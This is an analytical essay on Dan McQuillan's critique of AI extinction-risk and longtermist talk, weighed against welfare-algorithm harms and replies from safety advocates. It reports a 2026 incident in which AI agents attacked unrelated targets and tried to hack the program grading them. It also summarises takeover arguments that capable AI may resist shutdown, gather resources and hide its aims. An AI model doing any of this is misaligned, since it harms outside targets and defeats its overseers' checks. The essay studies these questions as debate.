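# Dan McQuillan's criticism of existential-risk, longtermist and AI safety framings

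## McQuillan, his account of AI, and the extinction warnings of 2023

Dan McQuillan is an academic at Goldsmiths, University of London, and a critic of both artificial intelligence (AI) and the people who warn that it could end humanity. He argues that these warnings obscure the harm AI already does and serve the interests of the companies that build it. His criticism depends on a view of what AI is that he developed several years before the public warnings of 2023.

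McQuillan took a PhD in experimental particle physics, then worked with people with learning disabilities, built websites with asylum seekers and led a citizen science project in Kosovo, according to his Goldsmiths staff page, *Dr Dan McQuillan*. *Dan McQuillan*, a biography from the Berlin festival transmediale, also lists digital jobs in the National Health Service and at Amnesty International, where he was director of e-communications. Platform.coop's *Dan McQuillan* gives his title at Goldsmiths as senior lecturer in critical AI. Bristol University Press published his book *Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

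### How AI works, in McQuillan's account

By AI McQuillan means machine learning, and above all neural networks: programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusts while it works through examples, and not from rules that a programmer writes. In *Towards an anti-fascist AI* (2019), a talk at Goldsmiths, he starts from a piece of elementary statistics, the least squares fit. Given a scatter of points (xᵢ, yᵢ), the computer looks for the straight line that lies closest to them. It chooses a slope a and an intercept b that make this sum as small as possible:

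Σ (yᵢ − a·xᵢ − b)²

Each term is the squared gap between the height of the line and the height of a point. McQuillan argues that machine learning does something very similar. The computer turns each case (a photograph, a patient, a benefits claim) into a vector, a list of numbers that places it as a point in a space of many dimensions. It then searches for the boundary between classes of points that gives the smallest total error. Engineers call the measure of error a loss function, which McQuillan (2023) describes in *Predicted benefits, proven harms* as the difference between current and desired output. Neural networks now mostly minimise measures other than squared distance, but they follow a similar procedure, repeatedly comparing the output with the target and adjusting their parameters.

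As McQuillan describes it, training picks up whichever features correlated with the target in past data, without separating causes from coincidences. In the 2019 talk he cited image classifiers of the time that labelled a school bus lying on its side, with high confidence, as a snow plough. He finds the same weakness more serious when the cases are people. In a 2022 ResearchPod podcast, *Developing AI for an anti-fascist future*, he compared it to guilt by association, since a person's score can depend on who their friends are or who was in the room.

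McQuillan's account of AI centres on the decision boundary. For example, a benefits office might use its files on past claimants, some of whom its investigators marked as fraudulent, to train a model that scores each new claimant. A cut-off score, which is a simple decision boundary, then divides the claimants the office pays from those it investigates. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview* of June 2023, McQuillan said that AI draws such boundaries whatever people apply it to, and that institutions then treat a superficial correlation as real because it comes as a number.

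One of his cases is NarxCare, an American database that uses medical and other records to score patients' risk of opioid overdose. In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, adapted from the book, McQuillan (2022) describes how the system counted drugs that vets had prescribed for sick dogs, because the prescriptions were in the owners' names. Hospitals and doctors then refused painkillers to people who needed them for conditions such as endometriosis. Many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult databases of this kind, so a doctor who distrusts the score cannot easily ignore it.

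McQuillan thinks that better data, the usual remedy proposed in such a case, would not fix the main fault. In the 2019 talk he argued that the trouble lies in imposing a single idea of what is best, which ends in ranking people as deserving or undeserving, even if the ranking is perfectly accurate. He also doubts that having a human check the machine's output would help much, because the institution's interests will override that person's judgement. This is a stronger claim than the familiar complaint about biased algorithms, and harder to test, since no improvement in accuracy would count against it.

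He extended the account to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, soon after ChatGPT appeared. These models learn the statistical structure of language by predicting missing words in sentences, which McQuillan (2023) called "a computational guessing game" in a February piece for his publisher's website. This is a fair description of the basic training task, but it does not establish what a system can do once it has become very good at that task. Much of the later dispute over AI's abilities is about that question.

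### From decision boundaries to authoritarian politics

The political half of McQuillan's account begins with the financial crisis of 2008. Governments cut public services while poverty and ill health raised demand for them, so officials needed ways to ration what remained. AI met that need because it could sort large numbers of people cheaply. McQuillan describes AI under austerity, in phrases quoted by Computer Weekly, as a "mode of allocation" that finds "statistically refined ways to divide an ever smaller pie". He adds that presenting the change as technical keeps it out of democratic debate, because a government can call a new rule about who deserves help a software upgrade instead of having to defend it.

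McQuillan also draws on Carl Schmitt's idea of a state of exception, in which the law is suspended in the name of an emergency. Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi Party member, developed the idea in the 1920s. McQuillan sees small versions of it wherever people are shut out of a service because of a score, with no stated reason or route of appeal. His model is the no-fly list, for which a leaked American guide required suspicion but no "concrete facts". He expects governments under pressure from climate change and migration to multiply such exclusions, until they in effect determine whose lives the state protects. He also points out that AI draws on the mathematics of regression and correlation, which the eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed.

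McQuillan told Computer Weekly, "I'm not saying AI is fascist", though he thinks the technology lends itself to fascist solutions. On the ResearchPod podcast he denied that his reading was deterministic and described AI as a stack, with a kind of computation at the bottom, then the institutions that push it into the world, then the social assumptions it carries. If "AI" includes the institutions, a cruel welfare policy carried out by algorithm is a harm of AI almost by definition. If it means only the computation, a critic has to show that the algorithm made the policy worse than clerks with paper forms would have done. The NarxCare case is some evidence of this, because the error came from automatic matching of records. The eugenic origins of correlation do not show this, since epidemiologists use the same mathematics to show that poverty makes people ill.

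Milan Stürmer and Mark Carrigan raise a related objection in their review for the London School of Economics. They praise the book's "brilliantly clear explanations" of machine learning and accept its concern that welfare systems trained on past injustice will deepen it. But they find that the technical chapters and the political argument are barely connected, and that the book lacks the detailed technical analysis its claims about society need. In their view, most of McQuillan's objections to AI are ones that twentieth-century critics already made to bureaucracy, and the specific link to fascism is "more tenuous". They also find his alternatives nebulous. McQuillan wants councils of workers and of the people AI affects to take control of technology, but his practical advice seems to them to amount to not using AI, which they grant may be right.

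The objection weakens the book's title more than its cases. A reader can accept that scoring systems harm poor people, and that McQuillan correctly explains how they work, without accepting that decision boundaries tend towards fascism.

### Existential risk and Bostrom's arithmetic

The people McQuillan criticises start from a different worry, existential risk (x-risk), which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now or, in its strong form, the overriding one. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and its donors pay for a large share of the work on AI safety. AI safety means research and policy work that aims mainly to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI systems, including a loss of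 human control over them. These groups overlap only partly, and many people in AI safety think the danger is near enough to matter even if one doesn't accept longtermism.

The best-known case for putting existential risk first comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw a larger one between the two wars, because only the second would also prevent all future generations.

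Bostrom put numbers on those generations. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, the future holds 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life. At roughly a hundred years each, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Now take an action that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. Its expected value, the size of the benefit multiplied by the change in its probability, is

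10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. Bostrom's wording is "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives", which agrees.

He considered this the cautious version because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including those, he reached 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He argued that even if that figure had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. The arithmetic is wrong, since the inputs give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰, not the 10²⁰ he stated. The error understates the benefit he was arguing for and does not affect the simpler calculation.

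The dispute is over the inputs to the multiplication. Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Nearly all of the hundred million are therefore people who would come into existence later, and anyone who thinks that failing to create a person is no loss to that person can reject the result on that ground. The calculation also provides no evidence that a given grant or law lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸, an amount nobody could measure. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a blog series that opens with Bostrom's passage, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such estimates are inflated.

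Bostrom proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb that people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He added that it cannot be an absolute principle because other moral ends exist. He mentions AI only briefly in this part of the paper, listing machine intelligence with biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology as possible sources of danger in the coming decades.

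### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public texts brought this literature's worry about AI into the news. The first was the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risk. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

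The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They also asked for new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, and watermarks on AI-generated material. The letter raised concerns about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the fear that "nonhuman minds" might replace humanity. In its answers to critics, the institute named discrimination, harm to workers and environmental damage as present harms that also needed work.

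Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported that the first signatories included two laboratory heads, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. The heads of the three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, did not sign. Circulating copies falsely listed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Pirate Wires described how poorly the organisers could check signatures in the first days.

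Some researchers with concerns like McQuillan's objected sharply to the letter. Its first footnote cites a paper on the dangers of large language models by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. In comments that Kahn collected, Bender replied that the harms were about the concentration of power in human hands and damage to the information ecosystem and to nature, and had never been about AI being too powerful. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was meant to restrain.

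The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, issued the second text, the extinction statement, on 30 May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence states that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with "pandemics and nuclear war". It contains no demand. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said people might object to the details of a longer statement.

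This time the signatories included leaders of the leading laboratories. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Mostaque signed both this text and the pause letter. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who created modern neural networks, headed the list of academics, and The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories in total. Musk did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had either. The release also called it crucial to address the harms that people already felt.

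The heads of the three leading laboratories did not sign the pause letter, which would have halted their work, but they did sign the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing specific. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, drew the cynical inference that the statement made the technology seem more powerful and left its makers' options open. The pattern fits this reading, but it would look the same if Altman feared extinction and thought a six-month pause badly designed. He had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance. Signatures are also weak evidence of belief. Two days after the statement appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it without thinking that AI threatened human extinction. He had read it as a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and he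 resolved to stop signing group statements.

McQuillan's *Predicted benefits, proven harms* appeared in *The Sociological Review*'s magazine on 6 June, a week after the statement. In it, he argued that the real risk of AI lay in its appeal to governments short of money and ideas. He denied that deep learning would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

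## McQuillan's case against existential-risk and longtermist talk

McQuillan's June 2023 article opens with a worry that was common that spring, that chatbots able to pass law and medical exams might soon turn into Skynet, the computer that attacks its makers in the *Terminator* films. He calls this discussion a "spectacle" and a "smokescreen", and argues that it hides the effects of the AI that institutions already use and the politics this AI encourages. McQuillan criticizes the general story of machines that threaten humanity. He does not mention the pause letter or the extinction statement, or address what either asked for.

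McQuillan makes four claims about that story: that it takes attention from everyday harms, that it serves corporate power, that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) is not heading for superintelligence, and that longtermism shares roots with eugenics and the ranking of people by IQ. He does not separate these claims, but they need different evidence. For example, a company can profit from a true warning, and talk of extinction could crowd out other news even if the danger were real.

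### Attention and everyday harms

McQuillan makes the first claim near the start of the article, writing that the smokescreen "diverts our attention" from AI as it exists today, and later complains of "a focus on existential risk that sucks attention from everyday harms". Much of the rest of the article describes those harms, which he calls algorithmic violence. His examples include software that helps decide which patients a hospital treats first or which prisoners are likely to reoffend, and the low-paid workers who label data for the companies. He also includes the carbon emissions of training, which he says are at least equal to those of planeloads of transatlantic passengers. He thinks AI's "real product" is insecurity, as people wait to learn whether a machine will take their job or turn down their claim for benefits.

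McQuillan gives no figures for news coverage, research money or parliamentary time, so his claim about attention rests on his impression of the debate. He also assumes, without defending it, that worry about one danger takes away from worry about another, but a legislature alarmed about AI might equally well regulate both.

McQuillan made this complaint before the warnings of 2023, so it did not begin as a response to the publicity around the extinction statement. He wrote in *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI* that "talking heads" were discussing "some imagined superintelligence" while real AI was "rolling over marginalized communities". The essay cites work up to 2019 and uses Alexa and Siri as its examples of conversational machines, which places it well before ChatGPT.

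He also made this charge against people who audit software for bias. In the earlier essay he wrote that the "fashionable liberal focus on algorithmic ethics" "diverts attention", because these auditors don't ask whether officials should be replacing democratic argument with software at all. Many critics of extinction talk want those auditors to get more attention. But McQuillan thinks the auditors and the people who warn of extinction both turn a political question into a technical one, so his claim about diverted attention is broader than the usual one. It is also harder to measure, because a newspaper that replaced its extinction stories with stories about biased algorithms would still, by his standard, be covering the wrong issue.

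### Corporate power and the welfare cases

In the June article, McQuillan implies, without plainly stating, that extinction talk helps companies. He uses the word "smokescreen", warns about venture capitalists "turning AI into a weapon against the rest of us", and advises listening to the people AI affects most before the "AI godfathers". That nickname refers to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Hinton and Bengio had just headed the list of academic signatories of the extinction statement.

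McQuillan was more direct about corporate power in *AI as Algorithmic Thatcherism*, an essay from late 2023. Margaret Thatcher's governments privatised much of the British state's property in the 1980s, and he argues that AI continues the process by making public services depend on technology owned by large firms, which then gain control over those services. If he is right, the firms have a motive to make AI seem powerful and inevitable. But this transfer of control happens when governments buy AI, and would happen whatever anyone said about extinction. McQuillan doesn't try to show that extinction warnings help the firms sell more or escape regulation, which he would need to do to connect the warnings to the transfer.

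In the essay, McQuillan supports his picture of AI in government with welfare systems in Australia and the Netherlands, which he presents as machine learning that punished the poor. The Dutch part of this is at least partly sound. Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigation, and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, whose work McQuillan links to in the June article, obtained and analysed the model. SyRI, a national system, is less certain. McQuillan describes how officials used it to search many government databases for people who resembled past fraudsters. For example, heavy water use might suggest that someone on a single person's benefit was living with a partner. Officials ran SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. A court in The Hague stopped its use in 2020, but the government never published the risk model, so outsiders could not confirm whether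 it learned from data.

The Australian half is wrong about the technology. Robodebt, the scheme that McQuillan's earlier essay calls "robo-debt", ran on long division. Officials took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had declared when claiming benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Her yearly income was

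13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000,

and spread over the whole year this came to

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

On paper, she had now failed to report A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and the government sent her a bill. Hundreds of thousands of people received such demands. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in July 2023, some months before McQuillan's essay.

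The case still helps him as a critic of automated welfare, because it shows automation making a harsh policy worse than it had been under clerks. Before Robodebt, staff checked the mismatches by hand and pursued about 20,000 a year. With automation the number rose to about 20,000 a week, and the people accused had to find old payslips to disprove the debt. But the case does not support the idea that the fault lies in neural networks or their decision boundaries.

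McQuillan had been more careful in the earlier essay, where he admitted that many welfare algorithms were "clumsy codifications of existing bureaucratic assumptions" and called machine learning the next step. His examples there include Swedish software that withheld benefits, Spanish software that rejected poor households' applications for electricity subsidies, and an Austrian system that scored job seekers and marked down women and disabled people. In one of his gravest examples, which involves no machine learning, he connects suicides among disabled British people to the reassessments that declared them "fit for work". Contractors' staff carried out these reassessments with a points table. The study he cites in support is about suicides during the recession of 2008–10, so it does not test the connection.

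### Superintelligence

McQuillan writes in the June article that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, was "still far from being attainable", and that superintelligence was not imminent. He also makes the stronger claim that nothing in the machinery "even borders on" intelligence, and that deep learning is not on the way to a superintelligence that could threaten civilisation.

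He supports the stronger claim by describing a "double illusion", in which people mistake AI for thought because they have already mistaken the mind for a kind of computer. He argues that large language models are "bullshit engines" because training rewards plausible text and gives them no model of causes or meanings. He also uses the phrase in a social sense, comparing the models' output to that of marketing departments and middle managers, who produce reasonable-sounding arguments detached from anyone's life.

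Even if McQuillan is right about the mind, and a neural network therefore does not think, a program that doesn't think can still break into a computer network or help to design a weapon. He can hardly deny this, because the rest of his case depends on the claim that thoughtless optimisation already ruins lives through benefits offices and border controls. If that harm needs no intelligence, a lack of intelligence can't by itself rule out harm on a larger scale. He needs a reason to think that the models' abilities will stop growing, and his account of how they work doesn't provide one.

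### IQ, eugenics and longtermism

McQuillan's fourth claim begins with the word "general" in AGI. He writes that the concept has its roots in the use of statistics on people, and mentions the history of IQ and the eugenics movement. That history goes back at least to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Spearman attributed the correlations to a single underlying quantity, which he called general intelligence. Eugenicists took up the idea because it let them put everyone on one scale.

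The objection is most useful against the idea of a single scale of intelligence. People who speak of superintelligence usually imagine a line that runs from mice through humans to machines. If intelligence is instead a loose collection of skills, "far more intelligent than any human" may not describe anything definite. This is a fair challenge to loose talk about superintelligence, but a safety researcher can meet it by dropping the word, listing abilities such as hacking, deception and AI research, and asking what a system with all of them could do.

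The step from AGI to longtermism is much weaker. McQuillan writes that AI is "great at ranking people into superior and inferior" and can therefore bring to life Silicon Valley's commitment to longtermism. For support, he links to a 2021 attack on longtermism in the magazine *Current Affairs* by the philosopher Émile Torres. He quotes no longtermist, though some evidence was available to him. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children, among the ways humanity could lose its future. But Bostrom also thought that human evolution was too slow for this to matter before other developments overtook it.

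Even if longtermism's intellectual origins were damning, they wouldn't refute the argument for it. Bostrom's calculation, for example, counts every life equally and doesn't factor in intelligence. The size of the numbers would better support McQuillan's conclusion. If a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth a hundred million lives, almost any harm to people alive now can look small by comparison, and a powerful person who took the calculation literally might treat the poor as expendable without believing in eugenics. This objection would fit McQuillan's fear that AI will be used to decide who is "disposable", but he doesn't make it.

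### Silicon Valley and the far right

McQuillan thinks necropolitics is more pressing than the distraction itself. The term comes from the Cameroonian theorist Achille Mbembe and means the use of power to dictate how some people may live and how others must die. McQuillan expects necropolitics to grow from the small states of exception he describes, such as a rejected visa or a blocked Airbnb account, which he compares to what the French theorists Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari called microfascism.

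Instead of superintelligence, McQuillan warns of a political danger, a "convergence between Silicon Valley" and the far right. He had suggested this link in the earlier essay, where he wrote of elitism in Silicon Valley, belief in natural hierarchies of intelligence and "leanings toward corporatist authoritarianism". At the time, he saw the end point as a welfare state that would "optimize out" people whom the Nazis had called useless eaters.

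In 2025 McQuillan took the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) as confirmation of the forecast. President Trump created DOGE in January of that year to cut federal spending and staff, and Elon Musk led it for its first months. DOGE fits the forecast in several respects. Musk, who owned an AI company, worked inside a right-wing populist government, and his staff used AI to decide what to cut. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used a language model to choose contracts for cancellation at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and that the program produced badly wrong estimates of some contracts' value. Musk had also signed the pause letter, and in 2022 he had called a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill "a close match for my philosophy".

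This is the best evidence for any of McQuillan's predictions, but it supports only part of them. DOGE shows that a technology magnate and a right-wing government can work together and use AI as a tool. It doesn't show that longtermism brought them together, because the wish to shrink the American government is far older than longtermism and doesn't depend on a theory about the distant future. The AI didn't set the policy either, since Trump and Musk had decided on deep cuts before anyone ran a contract through a language model.

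### Councils and decomputing

McQuillan's remedy has become more radical over time. In the earlier essay he wanted to rebuild AI around other values as an "alter-AI", starting with care, by which he means the undervalued work of looking after people. By June 2023 he was calling for a movement to replace AI and borrowed the Luddites' demand to "put down all machinery hurtful to the commonality". He now goes further with a programme he calls decomputing, in which he rejects both AI and large-scale computing in favour of small technology that its users govern together.

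The people who would do the governing would meet in people's councils, which the earlier essay describes as local assemblies that join into federations, modeled on the citizens' assembly of ancient Athens. Everyone has an equal say, and there are no elected representatives. The councils would interrupt the state's use of AI by bringing in the people it ignores. McQuillan also wants workers' councils inside technology companies, because liberal democracy does not extend to the workplace and employees who object to a project have no vote on it.

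McQuillan does not trust the state to do this job. Governments buy and run many of the systems he objects to, and he thinks formal audits and cleaner datasets suit officials because they make a cruel policy look properly checked. His distrust is reasonable in the welfare cases, where the regulator and the offender were parts of the same government. But while an assembly in one city might well stop the local benefits office from scoring its claimants, it has no power over a company that trains a model in another country, and McQuillan doesn't explain how it would gain any.

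In calling for decomputing, McQuillan also asks for much more than the pause letter's signatories, who wanted six months without bigger models. He wants to do without the models altogether. If enough of the world followed him, this would remove both the harms he worries about and the danger that concerns AI safety researchers.

### The slowdown call of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI progress had been speeding up since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Second, in a recent incident at OpenAI, a large group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to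 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps, with training continuing throughout. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

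Huamani (2026) collected the reactions for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. Sam Altman agreed that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and OpenAI also promised access to evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis supported the direction of the plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Huang said that no new laws or regulations were needed.

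Amodei also wrote that the idea of a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. He compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He and McQuillan therefore had fairly similar views of the systems of 2023, although Amodei had signed the extinction statement that May. They disagreed about what would come next. By 2026 Amodei was basing his argument on an attack that had already happened, so McQuillan's earlier phrase "imagined superintelligence" doesn't fit that argument well.

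McQuillan's claim about corporate power fits the episode better. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Hassabis wanted a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund, and Musk thought competitors could judge a new model better than officials could. All three proposals would leave much authority with the companies. But so would those of Zuckerberg and Huang, who wanted each company to set its own pace and did not appeal to catastrophe. Technology executives seem to prefer to keep control whether or not they talk about extinction. Amodei and OpenAI were also asking for binding government rules, which would be unlikely if the aim of such talk were to avoid them.

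Other critics raised the same suspicion without sharing McQuillan's view of the technology. A few days before Amodei's essay, Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, doubted the industry's intentions but allowed that some of the worries were legitimate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made serious harm more likely. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should police itself. He concluded that people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop giving him so much power. This conclusion is easier to defend than McQuillan's position because it does not require believing that the danger is imaginary.

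In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalled that he had long ago stopped asking only whether to build AI and begun asking how, because the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern them. McQuillan still asks whether it should be built. The evaluators in Amodei's plan would check that a company trains its models safely, but they would have no say over a benefits office that used a safe model to decide whose payments to stop.

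## Replies from AI safety advocates and from the left

People who work on AI safety have rarely answered McQuillan. No post on the EA Forum or LessWrong, where they do much of their arguing, appears to reply to him by name, although contributors do respond to better-known critics. For example, *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* is a 2026 forum review of a book by the novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow. Stürmer and Carrigan did criticise McQuillan by name, but they were reviewing his social theory, not defending AI safety.

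The closest thing to a direct reply came from Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford who had told a parliamentary committee in January 2023 that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That June he wrote to McQuillan on Twitter, calling *Resisting AI* "excellent" and accepting its point that AI offers new ways of suppressing labour. But he warned that comparisons with earlier technologies can make people too confident about the future. The other replies are to critics who make similar arguments to McQuillan's, and some do not address what is particular to his.

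### Motive and truth

One objection to McQuillan's suspicion of corporate power is that a company can profit from a true claim. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) examine the quarrel between researchers who study present harms and those who worry about losing control of AI. They accept most of this suspicion, agreeing that talk of extinction makes a company's product look powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and helps executives dominate discussions of regulation. It can also lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, or that apply only to future systems. But they treat these benefits as a separate question from whether the danger is real.

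McQuillan can call the warning about existential risk a smokescreen even if it is true. But his claim that the "real risk" lies elsewhere depends on the danger being false, or at least remote. If it were real and near, the sensible response to companies misusing the warning would be to stop them from controlling the discussion and to keep discussing the danger.

A speaker's motive matters more when their word is the only evidence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives", adding that this was no marketing stunt. Two months later Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, commented on the laboratories' work on better algorithms. Constantin (2026) quoted him in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* as saying, "I think they should stop that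 right now". Neither statement makes much sense as advertising. Both are good evidence that the speakers are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

AI safety advocates also argue from motive. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works mainly on the safety side, suggests that some critics dismiss existential risk because their politics leads them to see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups. A danger that would kill everyone equally doesn't fit that picture. He admits that he is speculating. His guess about motives, like OpenAI's revenue, is not relevant to whether AI is dangerous.

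McQuillan has not replied to the point about sincerity, but he could say that it supports his argument, since an ideology works best through people who believe it. Bristow and colleagues give this reply some support, because they think well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote corporate interests. It would be a good answer about the effects of the warnings, but it would not help him show that the warnings are mistaken.

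### The danger to people now alive

McQuillan presents longtermism as the ideology that underpins Silicon Valley, but a person can fear an AI takeover without caring about the distant future. Häggström's case for that fear is that people can fairly soon build a machine far better than any human at the skills that matter for taking control, and that its goals may conflict with human welfare unless its makers take great care.

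For the second premise, Häggström relies on two ideas from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to avoid shutdown, acquire resources and hide its aims while it is weak. Häggström grants that nobody has proved either thesis the way one proves a theorem. But neither thesis depends on the value of future generations.

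The arithmetic doesn't depend on it either. About 8 billion people are alive, so one percentage point of extinction risk comes to

8 × 10⁹ × 0.01 = 8 × 10⁷ expected deaths,

or 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Bostrom's calculation used a far smaller change in probability, 10⁻⁸. If only people now alive count, that change is worth

8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 80 lives.

Bostrom has to count future generations to argue that a tiny risk is important, but someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent or more does not need to do so.

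Christiano thinks the risk is much higher. He led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, and Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced him, gave a similar warning.

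Christiano put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his three-year figure as near 50 per cent if the laboratories take no active steps to prevent a takeover. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he also gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. A takeover is not the same as extinction, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If a takeover killed one person in ten, a 10 per cent chance of it would again come to 80 million expected deaths.

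These figures are one expert's judgement, and nobody can check them against past takeovers. In his June 2023 article McQuillan wrote that statistics, "even Bayesian", do not extrapolate to individuals or future situations in a simple causal way. He was attacking the scoring of people, but he could fairly apply the same objection to Christiano's figures. It would be a reason to distrust the 10 per cent, but not to replace it with zero, because zero is also an estimate.

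McQuillan's other writing suggests a moral answer, though he has not applied it to this argument. In the essay adapted from his book, he calls AI "a technology for managing social murder". The phrase comes from Friedrich Engels, who used it in 1845 for deaths from conditions that the people in power know about and leave in place. McQuillan could argue that such deaths should come first because they are certain and someone is already responsible for them. That is a reasonable ground for priority, but a company that builds a product it believes might kill everybody would be responsible in much the same way.

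Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument is valid, but he no longer likes to use it in public, because talk of people thousands of years from now is "unnecessarily roundabout" when readers and their families may be in danger within years. Such talk may even persuade them that the matter isn't urgent. If other AI safety advocates follow his advice, McQuillan's attack on longtermism will apply to fewer of them.

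### Shared causes and remedies

Interest in one of the two kinds of worry may also increase interest in the other. Häggström imagines two neighbouring fields, A and B, which together make up a larger field C. If the attention available for C is fixed, B loses whatever attention A gains. But if interest in A makes more people care about C as a whole, B may gain attention too. Only measurement can show which of these happens.

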